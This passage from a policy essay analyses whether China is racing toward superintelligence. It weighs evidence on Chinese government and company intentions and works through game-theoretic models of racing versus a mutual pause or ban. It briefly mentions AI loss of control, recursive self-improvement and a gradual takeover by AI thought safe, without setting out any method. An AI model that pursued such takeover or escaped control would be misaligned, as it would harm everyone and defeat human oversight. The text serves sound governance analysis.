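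The ambiguity also affects Johnson's own argument. He writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, yet the phrase he quotes from the 2017 plan contains the Chinese term. He concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, and infers the ambition from the rest of it. He also overreads the AI+ plan, whose targets concern diffusion. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Afra Wang in a guest column for ChinaTalk, found that the plan does not cite AGI as the driver of the changes it describes and pays relatively little attention to frontier development.

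Even so, Johnson's documents refute the claim that Beijing has no interest in advanced general AI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also rejects it. She told NBC News, in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), that parts of the Chinese government had been interested in AGI and superintelligence "for a long time". But a government that wants AGI could still sign a ban on superintelligence, and none of the official texts Johnson quotes mentions superintelligence. The word appears in his article only because he quotes Alibaba's chief executive.

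### Alibaba's roadmap

Eddie Wu gave that speech at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025. He said AGI "now appears inevitable" and described three stages toward superintelligence. AI would first learn from human writing, then act for people by using software and other tools, and finally surpass them by learning directly from the physical world and rebuilding its own models. NBC News called Alibaba the first of China's established technology giants to explicitly invoke AGI and superintelligence. Pethokoukis cited the roadmap as a reason to fear an American moratorium, while Johnson cited it as a sign that the Party-state now thinks general intelligence is attainable.

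The investment figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Alibaba (2025) said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years on AI and cloud infrastructure in general, and it had disclosed that sum before the speech. That is less than $18 billion a year. In 2024, Amazon spent $77.8 billion and Microsoft $75.6 billion, by ChinaTalk's count. In May 2026, Wu said that spending would "far exceed" 380 billion yuan over the next five years, according to Yicai Global (2026). Alibaba would need to spend about 633 billion yuan over five years just to match the original annual rate.

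Wu also had a commercial interest. Sheehan told NBC News that for all the grand talk, "they're selling cloud services", and Alibaba's share price rose sharply after the speech. But Wu's motives matter less than they might seem to, because a data centre can train a dangerous model equally well whether it was built for profit or out of conviction.

Alibaba became more explicit in September 2026, when it said it was working on recursive self-improvement and planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters on the way to superintelligence, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip, CEO Eddie Wu calls it 'most powerful'* (2026). It did not say whether it meant AI that helps engineers or AI that designs its successor alone. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reported that the company was targeting more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032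 and that its new home-grown chip was due to enter mass production in early 2027. Younger companies had said similar things earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called AGI "our destination", and Tang Jie of Zhipu described his company's research as concerned with superintelligence. At least some Chinese developers are clearly trying to build superintelligence.

None of these plans is state policy, but the Party has tolerated them. Wang describes how Chinese technology companies stopped announcing grand visions after regulators punished Jack Ma in 2020, and how founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing in public. If the leadership objected to superintelligence as a goal, Wu would hardly have promoted it at two successive annual conferences that Alibaba hosts with the local government. But the Party risks little by tolerating the goal while it is still distant. Its tolerance shows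 that Beijing has not yet decided to forbid superintelligence, but not what it would do if Alibaba came close.

### AI as a strategic asset

The Chinese state also puts large sums of its own into AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in AI financing over five years, and its chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". The third round of a national fund for chip manufacturing came to $47 billion. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate takes both as signs that China is racing.

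The money shows that Beijing regards AI as a strategic asset, but not that it has chosen to race to build superintelligence. As the Skeptic replies, the bank's programme also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials, and narrower economic or military aims could justify the chip fund. But the bank's chairman did name computing centres as a priority, and a later superintelligence project could use them, so the spending makes a Chinese race more feasible.

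### The sincerity objection

Chinese officials have often spoken in favour of caution. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, for example, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as "diplomatic rhetoric" meant to avoid alarming the Americans. The suspicion is that a country in second place can endorse caution without losing ground, because any slowdown would hold back the leader more. Once it caught up, it would no longer have that reason for restraint and could drop the policy. Chinese state media attacked slowdown proposals in 2026, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

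The logic is sound, within limits. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China is sincere, meaning that it would keep a mutual halt. If a sincere China and an insincere one would each endorse caution nine times in ten, an endorsement leaves the estimate at 30%. An act is more informative if an insincere China would be less likely to do it. Suppose a sincere China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres six times in ten, and an insincere one only twice in ten. Admitting them would raise the estimate to (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 56%. In the trust dilemma described earlier, halting was the better choice only if the rival was more than 50% likely to halt too, so the rise from 30% to 56% would change America's best response.

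The Party has been willing to slow China's AI industry even though it badly wants the industry to succeed. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the public, at a time when American companies were far ahead. But the delay came from the 2023 rules on what chatbots may tell the public, so it is only weak evidence of whether China would accept similar delays to avoid losing control of AI.

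The second half of the objection, that China would abandon caution once it caught up, is plausible if Chinese leaders want a halt only to hold back the United States. But if they fear that nobody could control a superintelligence, catching up would not make building one any safer, and they would still have the same reason to stop.

Calls for restraint from the leading country deserve the same suspicion, since a halt would preserve its advantage. Dario Amodei has called for a worldwide slowdown, while his company, Anthropic, favours a firm American lead. He may well be sincere about both, but Chinese officials could see them as a single plan to stop the race while America is winning. Aschenbrenner recommends almost exactly that, advising Washington to offer terms only after victory is certain. If Chinese officials judged American statements the way sceptics judge Chinese ones, they would ignore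 any call for restraint that required no sacrifice from the United States.

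## The case that Beijing is pursuing something else

Aschenbrenner and Tegmark disagree about what China will do, but both expect superintelligence to dominate its leaders' thinking once they understand it. Many China specialists think those leaders are focused instead on putting AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, making their own chips, and keeping AI from disturbing public order. On this view, Beijing has not yet taken up the question of whether to build superintelligence, so it is neither racing to build it nor giving it up.

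Chinese officials are focused on domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, September 2026). *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, September 2026) adds that, internationally, China favours cheap "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, because it thinks the dominant AI power may be the one with the most users.

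### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies AI governance, goes further. He argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is false, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Much of the evidence about who tells the story that the US is in an AI race with China appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), which Yi-Ling Liu based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned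 the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

These examples show that the story is useful to the people who tell it, but it could still be true. Liu also traces the idea to researchers and Biden administration officials who feared AGI and had nothing to sell. The phrase "almost entirely" is also too strong. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who once briefed Xi on AI, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in the *People's Daily*, as ChinaTalk reported. Chinese writers do describe AI as a contest between great powers, but they seldom say that whoever builds superintelligence first will win for good.

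In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report that most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argue that the real race to AGI is among American companies.

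Their most telling evidence is that Beijing promoted the adoption of AI after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that, according to The Wire China, matched the best Western ones. A government determined to reach AGI first would have had good reason to invest heavily in those companies' next models. Several state-led funds did invest in Zhipu in March 2025, but ChinaTalk judged that the sums would not change the scale of its funding.

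### What the "AI Plus" plan requires

The main document behind this view is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus" or "AI+". This plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, is best known for its targets of more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

Those figures apply to "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents", not to the whole economy. The devices include AI-equipped phones and computers, internet-connected cars, household robots and wearables, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The plan does not define the rate, which could mean a share of people, of companies or of products sold. If it is a share of devices, China could get much of the way to the targets as people replace their old phones. Meeting the targets would show that AI had spread widely, but it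 would show almost nothing about how close China was to superintelligence.

Most of the plan is similarly practical. The State Council wants AI used in crop breeding, elder care, teaching, disaster warning and awarding public contracts. Concerned about social stability, it tells officials to steer innovation toward fields that create jobs. It also calls for breakthroughs in AI chips because it wants China to be self-sufficient. A later plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, includes selecting 1,000 companies as models for the rest of industry.

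But AI Plus also supports research on new model designs and on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a company could use to train a much more powerful system. The plan shows Beijing's priorities but sets no upper limit on capability. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, Beijing mentions general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" toward it. Transformer reads this wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach.

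### Officials, laboratories and investors

In ChinaTalk's staged debate of April 2025, a Believer and a Skeptic argued over whether Chinese officials, laboratories and investors were each committed to building AGI. The Skeptic was most persuasive about officials. An AI "megaproject" from the years before ChatGPT had spent only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, its founder met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang, which the Believer took as a sign of serious state backing. But in the government work report that he and Li reportedly discussed, the government promised wider use of large models, along with AI-enabled phones and computers, and did not call for a push toward AGI.

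The Believer had a better case about the labs. The head of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and the founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu were nearly as emphatic. Baidu's chief executive disagreed, saying the most powerful AI of the day was "far from AGI".

Investors were even more cautious. Alibaba and Tencent had put $341 million into Zhipu, and Alibaba had put $1 billion into Moonshot, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters as large as the biggest American ones. But they were scattered among small and often underused data centres. The Skeptic blamed a lack of belief in AGI, and the Believer blamed American export controls. The scattering is weak evidence of what anyone believed, because rivalry between provinces and companies could also explain it.

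ChinaTalk decided that the Skeptic had won, especially on government policy. But it also criticised the question of whether "China" is racing, because that treats the country as a single actor when its company founders, officials and investors want different things.

In *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, offers three possible reasons for the gap between founders and officials. First, he thinks officials doubt that current methods will lead to AGI soon. Second, he thinks they treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and not as something one country can win. Third, he finds little belief in China that the first country to reach AGI would have an insurmountable lead. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued at a conference that once someone proves a technical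 path, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. The evidence for the third reason is thinner, because Chan quotes scientists and not the officials whose views he is explaining.

Chan argues that if Beijing were secretly racing to build superintelligence, it would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get, take over and pool the data centres of companies such as Alibaba, and stop laboratories from publishing their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was limiting chip imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, had seized no data centres and was promoting open models.

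Two of these indicators have since become less clear, though neither development looks like a crash programme. The new Five-Year Plan gives the central government more say over where data centres go, but DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains this mainly as an attempt to stop local officials from wasting money on data centres. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026, laboratory leaders said they were under no pressure to close their models. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* cites press reports suggesting that Beijing was considering restricting exports of the most advanced ones.

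Chan's indicators are better at detecting a short, intense push for superintelligence than a sustained, long-term effort. A government that expected decades of rivalry would also protect its own chipmakers, since Washington could cut off imports at any time. A country that is behind loses little by publishing its models, and gains users around the world. The evidence makes a secret Manhattan Project unlikely, but doesn't show that Beijing would turn down superintelligence if a Chinese company came close to building it.

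### Why a takeoff looks distant from China

By September 2026, Chinese companies were also working on recursive self-improvement. But Chan (2026) reported that month in a New York Times essay, *China is scared of AI*, that they thought a "takeoff", the start of an intelligence explosion, was still a long way off. He attributed this view to their limited computing power and slower progress, and said policymakers seemed to agree.

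AI research requires computing power as well as ideas. An AI agent might propose a thousand changes to a model, but finding out which ones work usually means training trial models, which takes up chips. A laboratory that needs its chips to serve customers and train its next release can run only a few of these trials. Better AI agents therefore speed up its research only a little, and its engineers see no sign of an intelligence explosion.

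The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in autumn 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed new models for lack of chips.

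China's chip shortage is a poor guide to when takeoff might happen elsewhere. An American lab with many more chips could reach it first, and Chinese leaders who judged by their own companies' progress would be caught by surprise. Their view might also change quickly if those companies got more chips.

Scarce computing power is probably not the only cause of Chinese doubts. A professor from China interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that people on the social network Weibo did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, or thought it was years away. The professor added that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". But German and British researchers described similar scepticism, so Silicon Valley may be the exception. The study had few participants from outside the United States, and its findings about other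 countries are speculative.

### Less reason to race, and less reason to halt

If this account is right, it weakens the main American argument for racing. If Beijing is trying to put AI agents in every office, it is not about to seize control of the world with a superintelligence, and the United States could slow down without losing to a Chinese crash programme. Some American officials have also defined victory as diffusion. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer.

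But American companies could still fear being overtaken. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes Dario Amodei's argument that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This argument would hold even if Beijing had no interest in superintelligence, as long as Chinese companies kept improving their models and the government let them. Qian replies that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Qian therefore thinks the fear is more psychological than technical, and that a larger lead would not remove it.

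If this account is right, China is also less likely to join a moratorium. Chan asks why the Chinese would agree to slow down if they do not think a crisis is imminent, when their companies are trying to close the gap. In the earlier payoff tables, a one-in-ten chance of disaster made a mutual halt, worth 3, more attractive than racing alone. If Chinese leaders put the chance at one in a hundred, the expected loss falls from 2 points to 0.2. Racing alone is then worth 3.8, more than a mutual halt, so the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

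That calculation assumes that they still value winning highly. If they expect to catch up quickly with whoever is first, they might value being first at 3.1 instead of 4. Racing alone would then be worth 2.9, slightly less than a mutual halt. Leaders who doubted both the danger and the benefits of winning would have little at stake either way. They might sign a ban on a technology they considered remote, because they would give up almost nothing, but they would make few sacrifices to get one. Limits on large training runs would be such a sacrifice, because they would immediately affect Chinese companies.

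### Whether the picture is out of date

Much of the evidence for this view comes from 2024 and 2025, and Chinese companies have changed since then. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Alibaba's roadmap already extended to superintelligence. The blogger thinks Chinese companies seem to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and that this could change fast.

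Spending has also grown. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has arranged a $29.6 billion loan as it raises its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, according to *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, from the South Korean news site OhmyNews. The upper figure is close to Amazon's 2024 spending, which the Skeptic had used to show how far behind China was. Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter was almost three times that of a year earlier. Some of this money must be going into serving customers, because daily use of ByteDance's Doubao models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026.

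The evidence about the government has held up better. Chan still found policymakers focused on supply chains and adoption in September 2026, and the AI Plus targets have not changed. But officials are more worried than they were. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with much stronger cyberattack abilities, and the head of China's main security agency later issued a rare warning that AI-led attacks threatened critical infrastructure. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly break into accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging service. Xi and other officials have also begun to mention loss of control, and the Party journal *Qiushi* has discussed an intelligence explosion. So far, Beijing has neither started a crash programme nor called for a halt in response.

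### How an American race could create a Chinese one

Even if China is not racing now, American belief that it is could lead it to start. Rendall and colleagues share this fear, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a potential self-fulfilling prophecy. In a trust dilemma, an American promise to win makes halting less attractive to China. If China then races, Americans will conclude that they were right.

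Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric about AI already affects arguments inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

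However, talk alone does not seem to be enough to start a Chinese race. American companies and officials have described a race since 2017, and Washington has restricted chip sales since 2022, yet Chan found no crash programme in early 2026. China has responded more visibly to demonstrations of new abilities. It issued its 2017 AI plan the year after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. The Politburo first mentioned general AI a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and the security chief's warning followed Mythos. An American system that visibly improved itself would therefore be more likely to start a Chinese race than any speech. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to lengthen the American lead, because each advance that did so would also be the kind of demonstration Beijing has responded to before.

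## Formal models of the choice between racing and halting

The payoff tables used so far take the value of racing as given. Researchers have built models that calculate that value from how far ahead one side is, how much speed it gains by neglecting safety, and how bad a disaster would be. These models show which assumptions lead to a race and which lead to a halt, but they cannot predict what Beijing or Washington will do because nobody can measure most of the inputs.

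### Trading safety for speed

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, if the team does not care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

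In this model, more enmity always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also raises the risk. Take two teams with full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows either capability, the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is one in three, and if both know both, it is about 42%. A team that knows its rival is close behind gives up safety because the rival could otherwise overtake it by giving up a little safety. Halving the enmity cuts the 42% risk to 23%. With five teams instead of two, still at full enmity, the risk when no team knows any capabilities rises from zero to 60%. The five-team case may be the better guide to the United States, where several companies are already competing.

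In this model, every team must take part, and a disaster can never be worse than losing to a hated rival. The model therefore cannot represent a government that fears extinction more than it fears American or Chinese dominance. It shows how dangerous a race could become, but not whether a state would choose to stay out.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this structure but let luck affect who wins. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

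1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when m is 5, and more than 99% of the time when m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state has little reason to give up safety unless doing so makes it much more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues think races become more decisive as a technology gets closer, citing the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States was spending heavily to build one. If superintelligence follows the same pattern,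 states will find it hardest to agree on a halt when it is most urgent.

In this version, states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. With one set of values for enmity and capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes a race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Accurate information might have prevented that build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which showed everyone that the two countries were close, started a race to put satellites into orbit. China and the United States already know a lot about each other's AI, because companies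 publish test scores and many Chinese models are free to download. Whether this knowledge makes them compete less depends on whether the gap looks too large to close by cutting corners.

The model also assumes that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In the model, a democracy racing against an autocracy responds by cutting its own safety. The assumption is doubtful for superintelligence, because if Tegmark is right, the Communist Party has more reason than most governments to fear it.

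### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, models two countries that can each either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. Exactly one country will build AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from using the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the risk of catastrophe.

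A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and mutual caution is also an equilibrium. The RAND report does not estimate which is larger, so despite its title, it does not establish that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

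If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, accelerating alone gains 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma if the expected cost is below 2.4 and a trust dilemma if it is above. If the second country can copy the first so quickly that B is 8, the gain falls to 0.6, and a much smaller risk is enough to make mutual caution stable. Tencent's Yao Shunyu thinks Chinese teams can copy any proven method quickly. If he is right, both China and the United States have less to gain from being first.

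Katzke and Futerman also describe the contest as a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, derives a simple rule for when that description holds. In its model, if both sides halt, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0. A side that races alone loses control with probability r, for a loss of D, and otherwise wins, for a gain of V. Its expected payoff is (1 − r)V − rD, which is negative when r is greater than V / (V + D). For a mutual halt to be stable, r must therefore exceed 50% if loss of control is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

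That rule does not depend on how much harm a country would suffer from losing the race. A country that fears losing more has more reason to worry about whether its rival will halt, but no more reason to race once it is sure the rival has halted. The prospect of a terrible Chinese victory is therefore a reason for the United States not to halt alone, but not a reason to refuse a mutual halt.

In both models, mutual restraint is stable when the expected harm from racing alone exceeds the gain. Cautious countries in the RAND model still build AGI, whereas restraint in the essay's model means not building superintelligence. The essay describes a ratio of nine to one as conservative, because loss of control would probably mean extinction. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, expect incentives to favour acceleration until governments create ways to coordinate.

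Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with income earned before AGI arrives. If careful development earns more than rushing during that time, cooperation becomes easier, especially when AGI is far off. Companies that sell AI agents are more likely to earn more by rushing, because customers choose the better model. In the example above, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and a country that accelerates alone earns an extra 0.1 a year. The expected loss from catastrophe must then exceed 3.3, rather than 2.4, for mutual caution to be stable. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

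These models describe countries that have yet to choose between racing and halting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models countries that are already racing, and reaches a bleaker result. If an AI disaster would ruin the country that waited as surely as the country that deployed the system, the loss counts equally against waiting and deploying, and cancels out. A worse disaster then gives nobody a reason to wait. Tan finds that the "suicide region", the conditions in which states rationally deploy a system at an expected loss, grows as the disaster gets worse. Smaller accidents would not stop the race either, because the prize would still be there.

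Tan presents this as a contrast with RAND's result, but the same cancellation occurs in RAND's model, where a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does. The difference is that Tan takes the rival's racing as fixed, which is what a mutual agreement would try to change. Tan's result is therefore a strong reason to doubt that fear alone will end a race, but a weaker reason to doubt that two governments could stop together. He proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm, or making the winner share the prize. No court could impose liability on a superpower, but sharing the prize resembles the bargain that Aschenbrenner wants Washington to offer.

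### A model of a moratorium

Unlike the earlier models, Roussel and colleagues' model gives two countries of unequal strength a choice between racing and pausing, with a disaster that can be far worse than defeat. It uses five variables.

| Variable | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ, capability gap | The frontrunner's lead, combining computing power, research progress and national wealth | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
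| W, winner's advantage | How much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely | 0 to 1 (winner takes all) |
| C, cost of uncontrolled superintelligence | The harm to both countries, relative to a safe win worth 1 | Can be greater than 1 |
| σ, uncertainty | How much luck affects who wins | Greater than 0 |
| s, safety level | The chance that the winner's system stays under control | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for a race |

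If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same formula, with 1/m in place of σ. A country that races while its rival pauses gains speed equal to the safety it gives up, which adds 1 − s, or 0.15, to its side of the gap. Roussel and colleagues measure the resulting boost to its odds as B = (1 − s)/σ.

The expected payoff for country i, facing country j, is

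P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

The first bracket is the value of winning, which is 1 if the system stays under control and −C if it does not. The second is the value of losing to a rival whose system might not stay under control. The model differs from Tan's here because a country that pauses can still win, and if it does there is no disaster. One country's caution therefore reduces the danger even when the other races, and the loss from disaster no longer cancels out completely.

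Each country has two thresholds for C. Let q be its chance of losing when both countries make the same choice, which is 1 − P for the frontrunner and P for the laggard. It will pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and it will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with q, so the laggard must fear loss of control more than the frontrunner does before it will pause.

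Roussel and colleagues use the four thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In "Preemption", the only equilibrium is for both countries to race. In "Trust", each pauses if it expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

### A worked example

This example uses the paper's value of 0.85 for s and assumes that σ is 0.1 and W is 1, so the loser of a safe race gets nothing. B is therefore 1.5. For equal rivals, q is 0.5, and the threshold for pausing alongside a rival is (1 / 0.15) × (1 − 0.223) × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

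| | Equal rivals (Δ = 0) | Frontrunner (Δ = 0.2) | Laggard (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Chance of winning by racing alone | 82% | 97% | 38% |
| Pauses if its rival pauses, when C is above | 1.59 | −0.38 (so always) | 3.56 |
| Pauses if its rival races, when C is above | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

For two equally matched countries, a mutual pause becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

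But with a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses even if its rival races once C is above 1.35, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard joins a pause only when C is above 3.56, so between those values it races alone. The payoffs when C is 2 show why. Each cell gives the laggard's payoff on the left and the frontrunner's on the right.

| C = 2, Δ = 0.2 | Frontrunner pauses | Frontrunner races |
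|---|---|---|
| **Laggard pauses** | 0.12, 0.88 | −0.26, 0.53 |
| **Laggard races** | 0.21, 0.51 | −0.20, 0.45 |

Whatever the other side does, the laggard does better by racing and the frontrunner does better by pausing. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. Racing also brings a 15% chance of disaster if the laggard wins, or under 6% overall, but at C = 2 the gain outweighs that risk. If China is the laggard, this supports the view that Beijing would exploit an American pause.

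In this example, the trust dilemma also arises only between close rivals. The Trust world exists only if Δ is less than about 0.13, so the frontrunner would win fewer than about 79% of races in which both made the same choice. With a larger lead, the frontrunner has so little to fear that lack of trust is no longer the obstacle, and the outcome depends on the laggard. Advocates of a halt who call the race a trust dilemma are therefore assuming that the two countries are fairly evenly matched. The model provides no way to convert a lead of six and a half months, or 16 times as much computing power, into a value of Δ.

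Modest changes to the other variables can reverse the result. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, skill and speed count for less, and the laggard joins a pause once C is above 1.57. With σ at 0.2, a mutual pause is the only equilibrium at C = 2. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the laggard's threshold falls from 3.56 to 2.19. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a reason to think W is below 1. Even a country that kept control of its first AGI would face misuse, a gradual takeover by AI it had thought safe, and the failure of later, more powerful systems, so it would not have won outright.

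### From a pause to a ban

Superintelligence still gets built when both countries pause in Roussel and colleagues' model, although they write about a moratorium. The two countries' probabilities of winning always add up to 1, so one of them ends up with a superintelligence that works perfectly. The pause is therefore an agreement to develop superintelligence carefully. This helps to explain the laggard's reluctance, since the agreement gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of safely dominating the laggard.

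A lasting ban would be different because nobody would win. The paper does not model one, but its formulas are easy to extend. Suppose a ban is worth 0.5 to each country, halfway between winning safely and losing safely. Suppose also that if one country breaks the ban, the other resumes careful development, so the defector has the same odds as a lone racer in the paper. Then only one cell of the table changes.

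| C = 2, Δ = 0.2 | Frontrunner keeps the ban | Frontrunner races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laggard keeps the ban** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.26, 0.53 |
| **Laggard races** | 0.21, 0.51 | −0.20, 0.45 |

The frontrunner, rather than the laggard, is now tempted to break the ban. It gets 0.53 from breaking the ban, slightly more than from keeping it, and remains tempted until C reaches about 2.23. The laggard gets 0.50 from keeping the ban and only 0.21 from breaking it. It would keep the ban even if C were 0, because breaking it would then bring only 0.32.

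At C = 2 the ban is therefore not an equilibrium, but neither is any other cell in the table. If the frontrunner breaks the ban, the laggard's best response is to race too, which leaves the frontrunner with 0.45, less than it had under the ban. The frontrunner gains only if the laggard is slow to notice or respond, so its incentive to break the ban depends heavily on the odds of detection.

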